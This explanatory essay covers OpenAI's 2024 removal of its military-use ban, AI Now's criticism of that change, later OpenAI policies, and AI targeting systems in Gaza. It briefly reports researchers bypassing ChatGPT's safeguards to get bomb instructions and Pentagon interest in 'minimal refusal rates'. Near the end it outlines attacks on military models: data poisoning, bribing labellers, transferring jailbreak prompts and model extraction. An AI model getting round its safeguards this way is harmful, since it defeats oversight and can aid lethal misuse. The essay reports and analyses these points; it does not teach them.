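# AI Now's criticism of OpenAI for lifting its ban on military use

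## The deleted clause and OpenAI's explanation

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from its published list of forbidden uses without announcing the change. Few people noticed, Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, until The Intercept broke the story that Friday in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the site that the new wording was vague and left questions about enforcement. She also found the timing notable given the use of AI in targeting in Gaza.

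The AI Now Institute is a New York think tank that studies the social implications of AI. Myers West was its managing director at the time. She holds a doctorate in communication and had earlier advised the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, on AI, according to Tech Policy Press's profile *Sarah Myers West*. By October 2026, AI Now listed her as co-executive director alongside Amba Kak.

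### What a usage policy does

The deleted words were in OpenAI's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may not do with its products. Most large AI developers have a similar policy. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 companies and research groups that build foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models adaptable to many tasks. The policies varied widely, with 127 distinct prohibitions among them, and only seven developers, including OpenAI, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content.

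Such rules bind customers because the developer writes them into a contract or a license. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), which companies and software developers accepted when they bought access, incorporated the usage policy by reference. Customers promised to follow the policy and to make their own users follow it. OpenAI could suspend access or end the agreement for "repeated or material violations", after making reasonable efforts to notify the customer and allow it to fix the problem. Customers also agreed to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over a use that broke the rules.

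All of those duties fall on the customer. Klyman notes that the developer alone decides what counts as acceptable use. It may still negotiate a custom contract with a buyer, such as a weapons manufacturer, whose plans the public list would rule out. OpenAI (2026) drew this distinction in a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, describing policy restrictions on "commercial users" separately from the terms of its agreement with the Department of Defense, the US defense ministry (also called the Pentagon and, since 2025, the Department of War). So the old ban was a condition that OpenAI set for others and could lift when it liked, and it never legally bound OpenAI itself to stay out of military work.

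AI developers first enforce their rules through the model, by filtering its training data and training it to refuse certain requests. OpenAI reported doing both for GPT-4. After that, enforcement depends on monitoring what customers do. OpenAI once reviewed applications before launch, but the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records that in October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It would instead use "a combination of automated and manual methods" to catch violations. From then on, a customer could start work on a military project without registering it, and OpenAI had to detect the project itself.

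Klyman is skeptical of how well enforcement works. Developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and researchers have found many ways around the technical filters. But he also expects corporate users to comply more than individuals do, since companies avoid legal risk. A defense ministry with a legal department probably resembles a corporate user. If so, a plainly worded ban can deter it even if nobody is checking, and the exact wording matters more than the weak enforcement might suggest.

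### The old text and the new

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces the relevant lines of OpenAI's old policy in an appendix. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues included them because their study, in which language models played the leaders of rival nations in simulated conflicts, was so close to the subject of the ban. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) quotes the replacement sentence in full.

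| | Until January 10, 2024 | From January 10, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General ban | "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" | "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" | "develop or use weapons", as an example of harm |
| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" | No mention |

The left-hand column ends with the military clause. The right-hand column contains the harm rule, whose other examples are promoting suicide or self-harm, injuring people, destroying property, and unauthorized activity that breaches the security of a service or system.

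On weapons, the harm rule is broader than the military clause, since it covers use as well as development. But OpenAI removed a ban on a whole field of activity. Read plainly, the military clause barred an air force from using ChatGPT's underlying model even to schedule aircraft maintenance, whereas under the harm rule somebody has to decide whether that use harms anyone.

The clause can also be read more narrowly. The words "military and warfare" appeared under a heading about activity with a high risk of physical harm. This could mean that OpenAI regarded everything military as high-risk, as The Intercept took it, or that the ban covered military activity only where the risk of physical harm was high, in which case payroll and translation were always allowed. Rivera and colleagues had to make a similar judgment about their own experiments. They concluded that simulated wars did not seem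 to violate the policy, mostly because they were not deploying anything in the real world, and they had their access through a research program that OpenAI had approved.

Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model also banned military and warfare uses, according to the same appendix. The lines quoted from Anthropic's policy ban designing or distributing weapons but do not mention the military.

OpenAI recorded the change in one line of its changelog: "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." This was accurate but incomplete. OpenAI rewrote the whole page that day and changed many other things, but a customer who relied on the changelog would not have learned that the military clause was gone. The line remains in the version of the policy that took effect on November 20, 2026.

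### How OpenAI explained it

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first explained the change in an email to The Intercept, giving a reason unrelated to armed forces. Felix wrote that the company had wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember and apply, because ordinary users all over the world now had its tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix described a principle such as not harming others as "broad yet easily grasped" and said the company had kept weapons and injury as clear examples.

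The Intercept then asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Felix declined to say. He answered that the rule barred any use of the technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure others, destroy property or breach security. He thus confirmed that the rule applied to the military, but left open whether the military could use the technology for purposes not on that list.

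In a further email, OpenAI gave a different kind of reason, saying it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". Felix's example was cybersecurity tools developed with DARPA, the Department of Defense's research agency. On January 16, The Intercept updated its article with a statement on military uses that it had received from OpenAI after publication. The Washington Times (2024) printed a fuller version the same day. In it, OpenAI said the DARPA work was meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it was "not clear" whether the word "military" in the old policy would have allowed this work. The company also said its policy still ruled out harming people, developing weapons and "communications surveillance", although the harm rule itself does not mention the last of these.

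Also on January 16, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, discussed the change at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that she said OpenAI was collaborating on DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition the agency had announced in 2023, and had begun talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Semafor reported that the ban on developing weapons would stay. According to OODA Loop, she presented the deletion as part of a broader update to keep up with new uses of the company's tools. In remarks Futurism quoted from the Bloomberg interview, she described the old policy as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it would rule out this kind of work.

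In those last two accounts, OpenAI described the old rule differently, as unclear in the written statement and as close to a total ban in Davos. OpenAI's own staff may have disagreed about what the clause meant, which the layout of the old text makes plausible. Either way, within six days of the deletion, the company had acknowledged that the clause was, or appeared to be, an obstacle to projects it wanted to do with the Department of Defense. Readability may have been a real motive for rewriting the page, but it is a poor explanation for removing these three words, which were already easy to read.

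The DARPA project did not require so large a change either. A sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity work would have cleared up the doubt and left the rest of the ban in place. OpenAI came closest to giving a reason for going further in Felix's first email, where Felix favored a few general principles over specific prohibitions. By October 2025, OpenAI had gone back to a specific rule of sorts, as its *Usage policies* (2025) forbade use for national security purposes "without our review and approval".

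It is also unclear when the work with DARPA began. Felix described it in January as something OpenAI wanted to pursue, but The Washington Times reported that the company changed its rules so that work with the Department of Defense could "proceed". If the collaboration was already under way in 2023, OpenAI was working with DARPA while the ban was still in force.

### How much the old ban had done

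The military clause had been in the policy since at least May 2023, when The Intercept was reporting *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military and spy agencies with maps and satellite analysis, had told a conference that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help its analysts make predictions a human might miss. The policy seemed to forbid such use, and The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce the rule in that case. A spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

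The coverage from 2023 and January 2024 contains no example of OpenAI turning away or cutting off a military user, and OpenAI did not offer one when it had good reason to. Its silence does not prove that it ignored violations, since the agency's official was describing a hope and companies often refuse to discuss hypothetical customers. The policy's enforcement terms were mild. If OpenAI found a breach, it "may ask you to make necessary changes", with suspension possible for repeated or serious breaches.

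In January 2024 The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform and found signs that US military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork. A DARPA program manager had said in October 2023 that researchers he funded had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained instructions for making a bomb. This was security research, and arguably useful to OpenAI. When The Washington Times asked whether DARPA had broken OpenAI's rules, the company replied that it had changed them to provide clarity and reduce danger.

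A bigger gap in the ban came from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and a major defense contractor. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models under its own terms through its cloud service, Azure OpenAI. In March 2026 the magazine WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Department of Defense had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, while the military clause was still in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays the findings. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms, but would not say exactly when the Department of Defense got access. The service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025.

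The evidence for the experiments therefore comes from anonymous accounts. The legal arrangement is better documented, because Microsoft had described it two years earlier. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reports Microsoft's statement that its own usage policies would apply if the Department of Defense used any OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. (The Intercept had by then sued both companies over the use of its journalism.) The article concerned a training seminar that the US Space Force hosted in October 2023, three months before the deletion. In slides for the seminar, a Microsoft employee suggested using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to make training pictures for battle management systems, the software with which commanders follow a battle and coordinate strikes. Microsoft said it had pitched the idea but had not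 begun carrying it out.

OpenAI also gave a presentation at the same seminar. Its spokesperson said that the company had no part in Microsoft's pitch, had sold no tools to the Department of Defense and had no evidence that anyone had used its models in this way. Even if all of that is true, the ban would still have had a gap, because customers who signed with Microsoft had not signed OpenAI's terms.

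Klyman describes the same difficulty across the industry. Cloud companies have their own use policies, which do not match those of the developers whose models they resell, and he found little evidence that they had built tools to enforce the developers' rules too. Contracts between developers and resellers often add restrictions, but these contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much they change the public policy. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI ever asked Microsoft to apply the military clause to Azure customers.

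The clause therefore mainly restricted direct sales from OpenAI to armed forces. As late as April 2024, OpenAI said it had made no such sale to the Department of Defense. Its first large contract with the department, worth up to $200 million, came in June 2025.

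## AI Now's objection to vague wording and unclear enforcement

After OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, Myers West of AI Now told The Intercept, "Given the use of AI systems in the targeting of civilians in Gaza ..." from OpenAI's policy. "The language that is in the policy remains vague," she said, "and raises questions about how OpenAI intends to approach enforcement."

Her claims about timing, vagueness and enforcement need different evidence. In her remark about timing, she presupposed that a military had used AI to target civilians in Gaza, but she did not say that OpenAI's models were involved. Her charge of vagueness concerns the new text, which OpenAI had presented as clearer than the old one. On enforcement, she said only that the wording left open how OpenAI would deal with violations, and did not accuse the company of ignoring them. The Intercept also reported, without quoting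 her, that she pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company.

Other outlets repeated the quotation without new comment from AI Now. Common Dreams and Truthout's *OpenAI Eliminates Ban on Use for Warfare and Military Purposes* printed both sentences and credited The Intercept. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* printed only the sentence about Gaza. Engadget and Common Dreams got a new statement from OpenAI. The AI Now Institute reposted The Intercept's passage on its site and added nothing. The criticism therefore comes from one interview, and much of the coverage put Gaza first. The objection to the wording got less attention, though it is easier to check against documents.

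### Legality, and the systems around a weapon

The Intercept also interviewed Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, but she did not work there in January 2024 and was not speaking for it. She had worked for OpenAI on safety and co-written a 2022 paper with its researchers that flagged the risk of military use.

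Khlaaf thought the old text clearly disallowed weapons development and warfare, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". She pointed out that much warfare is lawful, so a rule that follows the law will permit it. She was worried about safety because language models are biased and make things up, and she expected their use in war to add to civilian casualties whether or not the law allowed it. Her description of the new text is only partly right about the harm rule, which forbids developing or using weapons even where doing so is legal.

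Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, said the new wording "leaves open a space for OpenAI to support operational infrastructures" as long as the work does not count as weapons development in a narrow sense. She was referring to the command and control systems that officers use to direct their forces. In her view, weapons cannot be separated from those systems, and a company that supplied such systems while denying any involvement with weapons would be disingenuous.

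Myers West and Suchman made different complaints. One is that a rule is too vague for anyone to know what it covers, and the other is that a rule is clear but covers less. Which complaint applies to the harm rule depends on the use in question.

### Five uses under the old clause and the harm rule

| Use by a military | Military clause | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Forbidden, if the clause covered everything military | Allowed, with some doubt about buying weapons |
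| Cyber defense | Unclear, by OpenAI's own account | Allowed |
| Intelligence summaries | Forbidden, if the clause covered everything military | Depends on what the reader does with the summary |
| Ranking targets | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, but arguable |
| Turning spoken orders into drone commands | Forbidden | Depends on whether the software counts as part of a weapon |

When OpenAI lifted its ban on military use and relied on its rule against harm, uncertainty about which uses were allowed shifted from those least likely to kill anyone to those most likely to.

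Leave requests and travel claims harm nobody. The Intercept's example of procurement orders is a little harder to judge, because an order might be for ammunition, and OpenAI's rule against harm listed developing and using weapons but not buying them. Most administrative uses stopped being controversial at OpenAI long ago. In February 2026, the company announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that it was putting ChatGPT on a Department of Defense platform with 3 million civilian and military users.

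The harm rule is also fairly easy to apply to cyber defense. It forbids only "unauthorized" breaches of security, so it allows a team to test its own network. An attacker could use the same tool to find flaws, but the attack would break the rule.

The harm rule is harder to apply to intelligence summaries. An analyst might ask for a digest of a week's reports on a port. The digest itself is harmless, but if a commander uses it to decide which fuel tank to bomb, the model has contributed to destroying property and perhaps to killing people. Neither the rule's text nor Felix's reply to The Intercept settles whether the analyst has used the service to harm others, because neither specifies how many steps may separate an answer from an injury.

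Ranking targets looks like a clear violation, and the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). But a supplier could argue that the officer who picks from a list of targets is using a weapon, while the software only sorts the list. OpenAI took on similar work in December 2024, when it joined the weapons maker Anduril in a project to help operators assess incoming drones. A spokesperson called the partnership "consistent with our policies", Futurism reported.

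### The drone swarm trial

The last of the five uses is a real case, a $100 million competition that the Department of Defense opened in January 2026. It seeks software that converts voice commands into digital instructions and coordinates swarms of drones in the air and at sea. According to The Decoder, the contest lasts six months and has five phases, from writing the software to testing it in the real world.

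Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defense companies selected to compete. Two of those sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into instructions for the drones, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. A secondhand account, StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, adds that OpenAI would supply only an open-source model and help with installing it, and that it had not submitted its own bid.

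If a commander said, "Send six drones to the north bridge and attack the trucks," the software would write this out as a number, a location and an action, without choosing any of them. "Translation" is an accurate name for that task. But if the software recorded the south bridge instead, the drones would attack the wrong trucks, and a person might have no chance to notice the error, which could kill people.

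An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that any use of its models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. Sarah Shoker doubted that this offered any assurance. She had led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, and often gave feedback on its military rules, before leaving in June 2025. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she wrote that the policy can be read in more than one way. It forbids a voice tool in a kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) if the tool counts as helping to build a weapon, but permits it if one may judge the model separately from the weapon system around it. OpenAI did not tell the public which reading it used.

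By then the policy banned "weapons development" outright, including of conventional weapons. When SpaceX joined the same contest, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) described the field as "AI-enabled weapons development". OpenAI's assurance could therefore hold only if the translation software was not part of the weapon, an argument Suchman had anticipated two years earlier.

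It is unclear which usage policy the spokesperson meant. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives them their own usage policy. In the version posted with the smaller model, *Usage Policy*, OpenAI asks users to comply with "all applicable law" and does not mention weapons. The reports on the trial do not name the model, and these two accept only text, so another program would have had to transcribe the speech first. But if a contestant used one of them, OpenAI's assurance may have meant only that the contestant would obey the law. Khlaaf's 2024 complaint about legality replacing safety fits this policy much better than it fit the harm rule.

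Open-weight models also weaken enforcement. OpenAI can monitor traffic on its own servers and close an account, but it cannot monitor or cut off a copy running on a disconnected military computer. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research center about a WIRED article, lists secure offline use among the reasons for military interest in these models.

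### Whether later rules cured the vagueness

OpenAI's changelog records one revision between the harm rule and the October 2025 policy. In January 2025, the company said it had clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws". In October, OpenAI banned "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", which removed the doubt about buying ammunition. It also introduced the approval rule for national security and intelligence work, and barred customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

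This made the rules much clearer in some cases. An intelligence analyst no longer had to guess what a commander might do with a summary, because the work needed OpenAI's approval either way. But the policy gave no criteria for approval and left unclear whether approval could lift the ban on weapons. The drone trial took place while this policy was in force.

OpenAI published its Principles for National Security Partnerships on July 8, 2026. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the process behind them, and the company held listening sessions with employees, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles are far more informative than any of the usage policies. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. OpenAI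 declines to distinguish between offensive and defensive operations. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that perform critical targeting functions need "heightened scrutiny".

By OpenAI's explanation, human judgment means that people must make informed decisions about the conditions for using a system, including the type of target, the area and the length of time, but need not approve each action it takes. Suppose the commander in the drone example names armored vehicles as the target, marks out a valley and sets a limit of one hour. The drones could then pick out individual vehicles and fire without asking again, and this might satisfy the principles, depending on what "appropriate" means. Shoker had noted in February that there is no consensus on what adequate human supervision of autonomous weapons means in practice.

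The usage policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 brought these principles into the public rules. OpenAI kept the ban on weapons and extended the approval rule to law enforcement. It also added a section on exceptions that lets it exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions" after considering who they are, what they propose and which safeguards apply. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI does not list the restrictions it may lift. The ban on weapons could be one of them, and OpenAI would probably have to lift it to approve some targeting work, as the principles allow. The new text may not apply to older deals at all, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply.

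A military lawyer can now tell that all five cases require asking OpenAI, which is a real improvement on January 2024. An outsider still cannot predict OpenAI's answer in the last two cases, where the newer documents are more permissive than the harm rule appeared to be. Myers West had asked for clearer language. Where OpenAI provided it, the new wording mostly showed that the company might approve a request.

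### The case for judging each use separately

OpenAI has defended this approach since October 2024, when it said in a statement that its product policy and national security teams put every potential use through a formal process (OpenAI, 2024). It listed logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm as work it might support. The 2026 principles add that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context, so a list of forbidden categories will catch harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. The military clause had that fault if it really hindered efforts to secure open-source software. A reviewer who knows what the analyst's summary is for can judge it better than someone applying a general rule.

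OpenAI compares its method to the common law, in which courts make general principles more precise by deciding cases. But courts usually publish their decisions, whereas OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company", as far as law and security permit, and to announce any resulting changes to its principles. Employees may therefore learn how OpenAI ruled on a targeting system, for example, but the public would see only a change in the principles' wording. Without the rulings, nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI treats similar customers alike.

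Shoker's explanation is less generous. She argues that frontier AI companies keep their military policies vague and change them often so that their leaders can preserve "optionality", the freedom to accept work they have not yet thought of. She was well placed to see how OpenAI wrote such rules, but her essay draws only on public reporting and cites no internal documents, so her claim about motive is informed opinion. The effect she describes is easier to confirm, because OpenAI could join the drone trial without first changing its policy.

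She was writing before the July principles, which provide some of the candor she wanted but still leave the company's leaders a lot of discretion. Much depends on who exercises it. In November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* reported that the job had gone to Zier, who has a background at the Pentagon and would be judging its requests. Her experience should help her understand what a project involves, but it will not reassure critics who want distance between the decision-maker and the customer.

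### Who checks after approval

The approval rule partly addresses Myers West's doubt about enforcement. For national security customers, it restores the pre-launch review that OpenAI dropped in 2022. OpenAI can more easily police a customer who has described a project and signed written terms than one it must first discover. The November 2026 policy also requires companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models to get approval, which might narrow the gap left by Microsoft's separate terms.

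Much less is known about what happens once a project is running. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its account of a February 2026 deal, OpenAI faulted other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards, and promised technical protections and the involvement of its own experts instead. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) objected that the company did not explain how those experts could oversee an organization with more than two million service members. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told the site that only publishing the contract would clear matters up. The Intercept later obtained a version of the contract through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that every line of the section on "System Oversight" was blacked out.

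A model's refusals are another form of enforcement, and a document from the same lawsuit shows that the Department of Defense sought models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The document shows pressure on the only control that works without human monitoring, but it does not prove that OpenAI agreed to loosen its safeguards.

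OpenAI writes in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". In the same document, it offers public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. The company reviews a use beforehand and may build in safeguards such as audit logs, but it expects the customer's own government to do much of the checking afterward.

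Khlaaf, by now speaking for AI Now, agrees with part of this. She told The Intercept in September 2026 that private companies should not make decisions about warfare that belong to states, including which safeguards limit a military's use of AI. But she also called it a conflict of interest for AI companies to report on the risks of their own products, and wanted independent assessors to do it. Her position goes further than that of Myers West, who asked in 2024 how OpenAI would enforce its rules. Khlaaf does not think the public should have to depend on OpenAI's judgment at all.

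## The Gaza comparison and the reliability of AI in targeting

When Myers West spoke in January 2024 of AI and the targeting of civilians in Gaza, the only Israeli targeting system the public knew by name was the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends sites to attack. The Israeli military had described it on its website on November 2, 2023. Four weeks later, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* gave a much darker account, drawing on interviews by the Israeli magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Two more systems, Lavender and Where's Daddy, did not become public until April 2024.

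### The Gospel

Outsiders do not know exactly which data the Gospel uses. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) cites Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes US-Israeli military cooperation, who listed phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensors as likely sources. Other programs sort this material first. The Gospel then suggests a target, such as a rocket launcher or a command post, and an analyst decides whether to pass it to the forces.

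The main gain is speed. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thought the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, claimed 100 new targets a day for the 2021 war in Gaza, although press reports credit the Gospel with only about 200 in that whole conflict. These figures are hard to reconcile, but all are far above the old rate.

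Misztal stressed that an analyst reviews each suggestion. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the reviewer "need not spend a lot of time" on each one, and a source from the military's targeting division said officers felt judged by how many targets they produced. These accounts can all be true, because an analyst can review every suggestion but do so too quickly to catch many errors.

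According to the same sources, the Gospel recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected militants, including junior ones, and the target files included estimates of how many civilians a strike would kill. If so, many civilians died because commanders accepted their deaths in advance, and better software would not have saved them and might have found more homes to bomb. The Israeli military replied that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas uses the population as a human shield.

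The software also had a known weakness in its training data. Misztal's group reported that in 2021 the Israeli military had plenty of examples of targets, but had not kept examples of suspected targets that its analysts rejected. Such data would include many rocket launchers but few of the water tanks that an analyst once mistook for a launcher. Misztal hoped that the military had since fixed this.

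### Lavender and Where's Daddy

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

Human Rights Watch (2024) pieced together how such a tool works from press reports, a book by the commander of Unit 8200 (Israel's signals intelligence branch), and a 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI. The military starts with surveillance data on people it believes to be militants. An algorithm looks for traits they share, then searches the rest of the population for the same traits. According to the book, these might include being in a chat group with a suspect, or frequently changing phones or addresses. The algorithm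 gives each resident a score, and officers choose the score above which a person may become a target.

Many innocent people change phones during a war. Because militants are a small share of the population, even a low rate of false alarms flags many civilians. Suppose an area has two million people, including 30,000 militants. A tool that flags 90 percent of the militants and 1 percent of everyone else would list 27,000 militants and about 19,700 civilians, so roughly two in five people on the list would be civilians.

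Abraham's sources said Lavender made errors in about 10 percent of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked would have been marked wrongly. Human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the person was male. That check could not have caught a man wrongly marked as a militant.

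The third system, Where's Daddy, uses phone locations to alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm further technical details. A phone's location is weak evidence of where its owner is, because the owner may have lent or replaced the phone and cell towers give only a rough position. An operator would need other evidence to be sure who was in the house. One of the 2023 sources described strikes based on "a wide cellular pinpointing", often to save time.

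The Israeli military (IDF) rejected much of this in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm for each strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the military did not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

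The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the Unit 8200 official described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that had been used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The dispute over checking is harder to settle, because the military cites its directives and the officers describe what they did. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the Israeli military used any of these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

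### OpenAI's models in the war

Israel's military developed its own targeting systems, which differ greatly from ChatGPT. Myers West acknowledged this in *Mind the Gap*, an October 2024 paper with Khlaaf and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. They wrote that the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy "are not foundation models themselves" but set a precedent for relying on error-prone predictions. The Intercept had conceded in January that nothing OpenAI then offered could plausibly kill someone directly, since ChatGPT could not fly a drone or fire a missile. The war in Gaza showed what an army might do with a fast supply of targets, but it could not show how well OpenAI's models would perform the same task.

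A year later, the Associated Press' *How US tech giants supplied Israel with AI models* (2025) linked those models to the war. The reporters drew on internal company data and documents, and on interviews with Israeli officials and company employees. The Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology "skyrocketed" after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, according to the version published by Fortune (2025). By March 2024, the military's use of the two companies' AI was nearly 200 times its level just before the attack. That level may have been very low, and the figure does not separate OpenAI's models from Microsoft's.

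The Israeli military obtained OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, as the Pentagon reportedly did when it tested them in 2023. OpenAI could therefore tell the Associated Press that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. It also pointed to its rules against developing weapons and harming people. Microsoft declined to comment. Khlaaf, quoted in *Probes Reveal Depth of Big Tech Complicity in Israel’s AI-Driven Gaza Slaughter* (2025), called the findings the first confirmation that commercial AI models were "directly being used in warfare".

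The investigation described the military using AI to search intercepted messages and surveillance for suspicious speech and behavior, and to follow its enemies' movements. It did not show that an OpenAI model had selected anyone to be killed, but mistakes in this earlier step can carry through to selection. Khlaaf told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* about a case from the investigation in which software mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload". Someone caught the error, which could have put people on a target list. She blamed a large language model but did not name its maker, so the case shows how translation can affect targeting but does not show that OpenAI's software was at fault.

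In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, Fortune reported, but said it had found no evidence that they had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the statement but told Fortune that it did not explain how the military used Microsoft's products on its own servers. Microsoft's finding therefore does not rule out such use on those servers.

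Four months later, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said a review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. The company cited its rule against mass surveillance of civilians and made no finding about targeting. The case shows that a cloud company can withdraw services from a military customer, but also that enforcement can depend heavily on journalists, since Microsoft's earlier review had not led to any such step.

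### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf and colleagues broadened the criticism from one company's policy to the way governments think about dangerous AI. They argued that policymakers had focused on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected how armies were already using it to find, watch and select targets. This work is known as intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

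In their view, the focus on those weapons had produced the wrong controls. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no model had reached that threshold in 2024, and a small model tuned on military data can do a narrow military job better than a large one. Attackers can also extract training data and copy a model's behavior by querying it, so it is not enough to keep secret the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).

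They also wrote that developers train foundation models on personal information about ordinary people, taken from the web or bought from data brokers. This information is useful for surveillance, so a model could link commercial data to a military's target list, and an adversary could use the model against the people whose data it contains. They added that nobody has a reliable way to remove such data after training, and that attempts to make models "unlearn" it can let others reconstruct it.

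This is the weakest step in the paper, because Khlaaf and colleagues give no example of a military finding a target in a commercial model's training data. Lavender reportedly relied on Israel's own surveillance, and the Associated Press later described commercial AI processing messages that the Israeli military had intercepted. Removing personal data from the training sets would not have prevented either use. It might do more to protect people with a large presence online, such as soldiers or officials whom a foreign intelligence service wants to identify.

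Their security argument is stronger. An adversary can plant malicious examples on websites that developers are likely to scrape, or bribe one of the many workers who label data and rate a model's answers. It can also find prompts that bypass a public model's safeguards, then try them on a military version built from it. Military engineers normally require traceability, meaning a record of every component and where it came from, but commercial developers cannot supply such a record for billions of web pages. The US Navy's chief information officer had already advised against commercial models for operational use, citing their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

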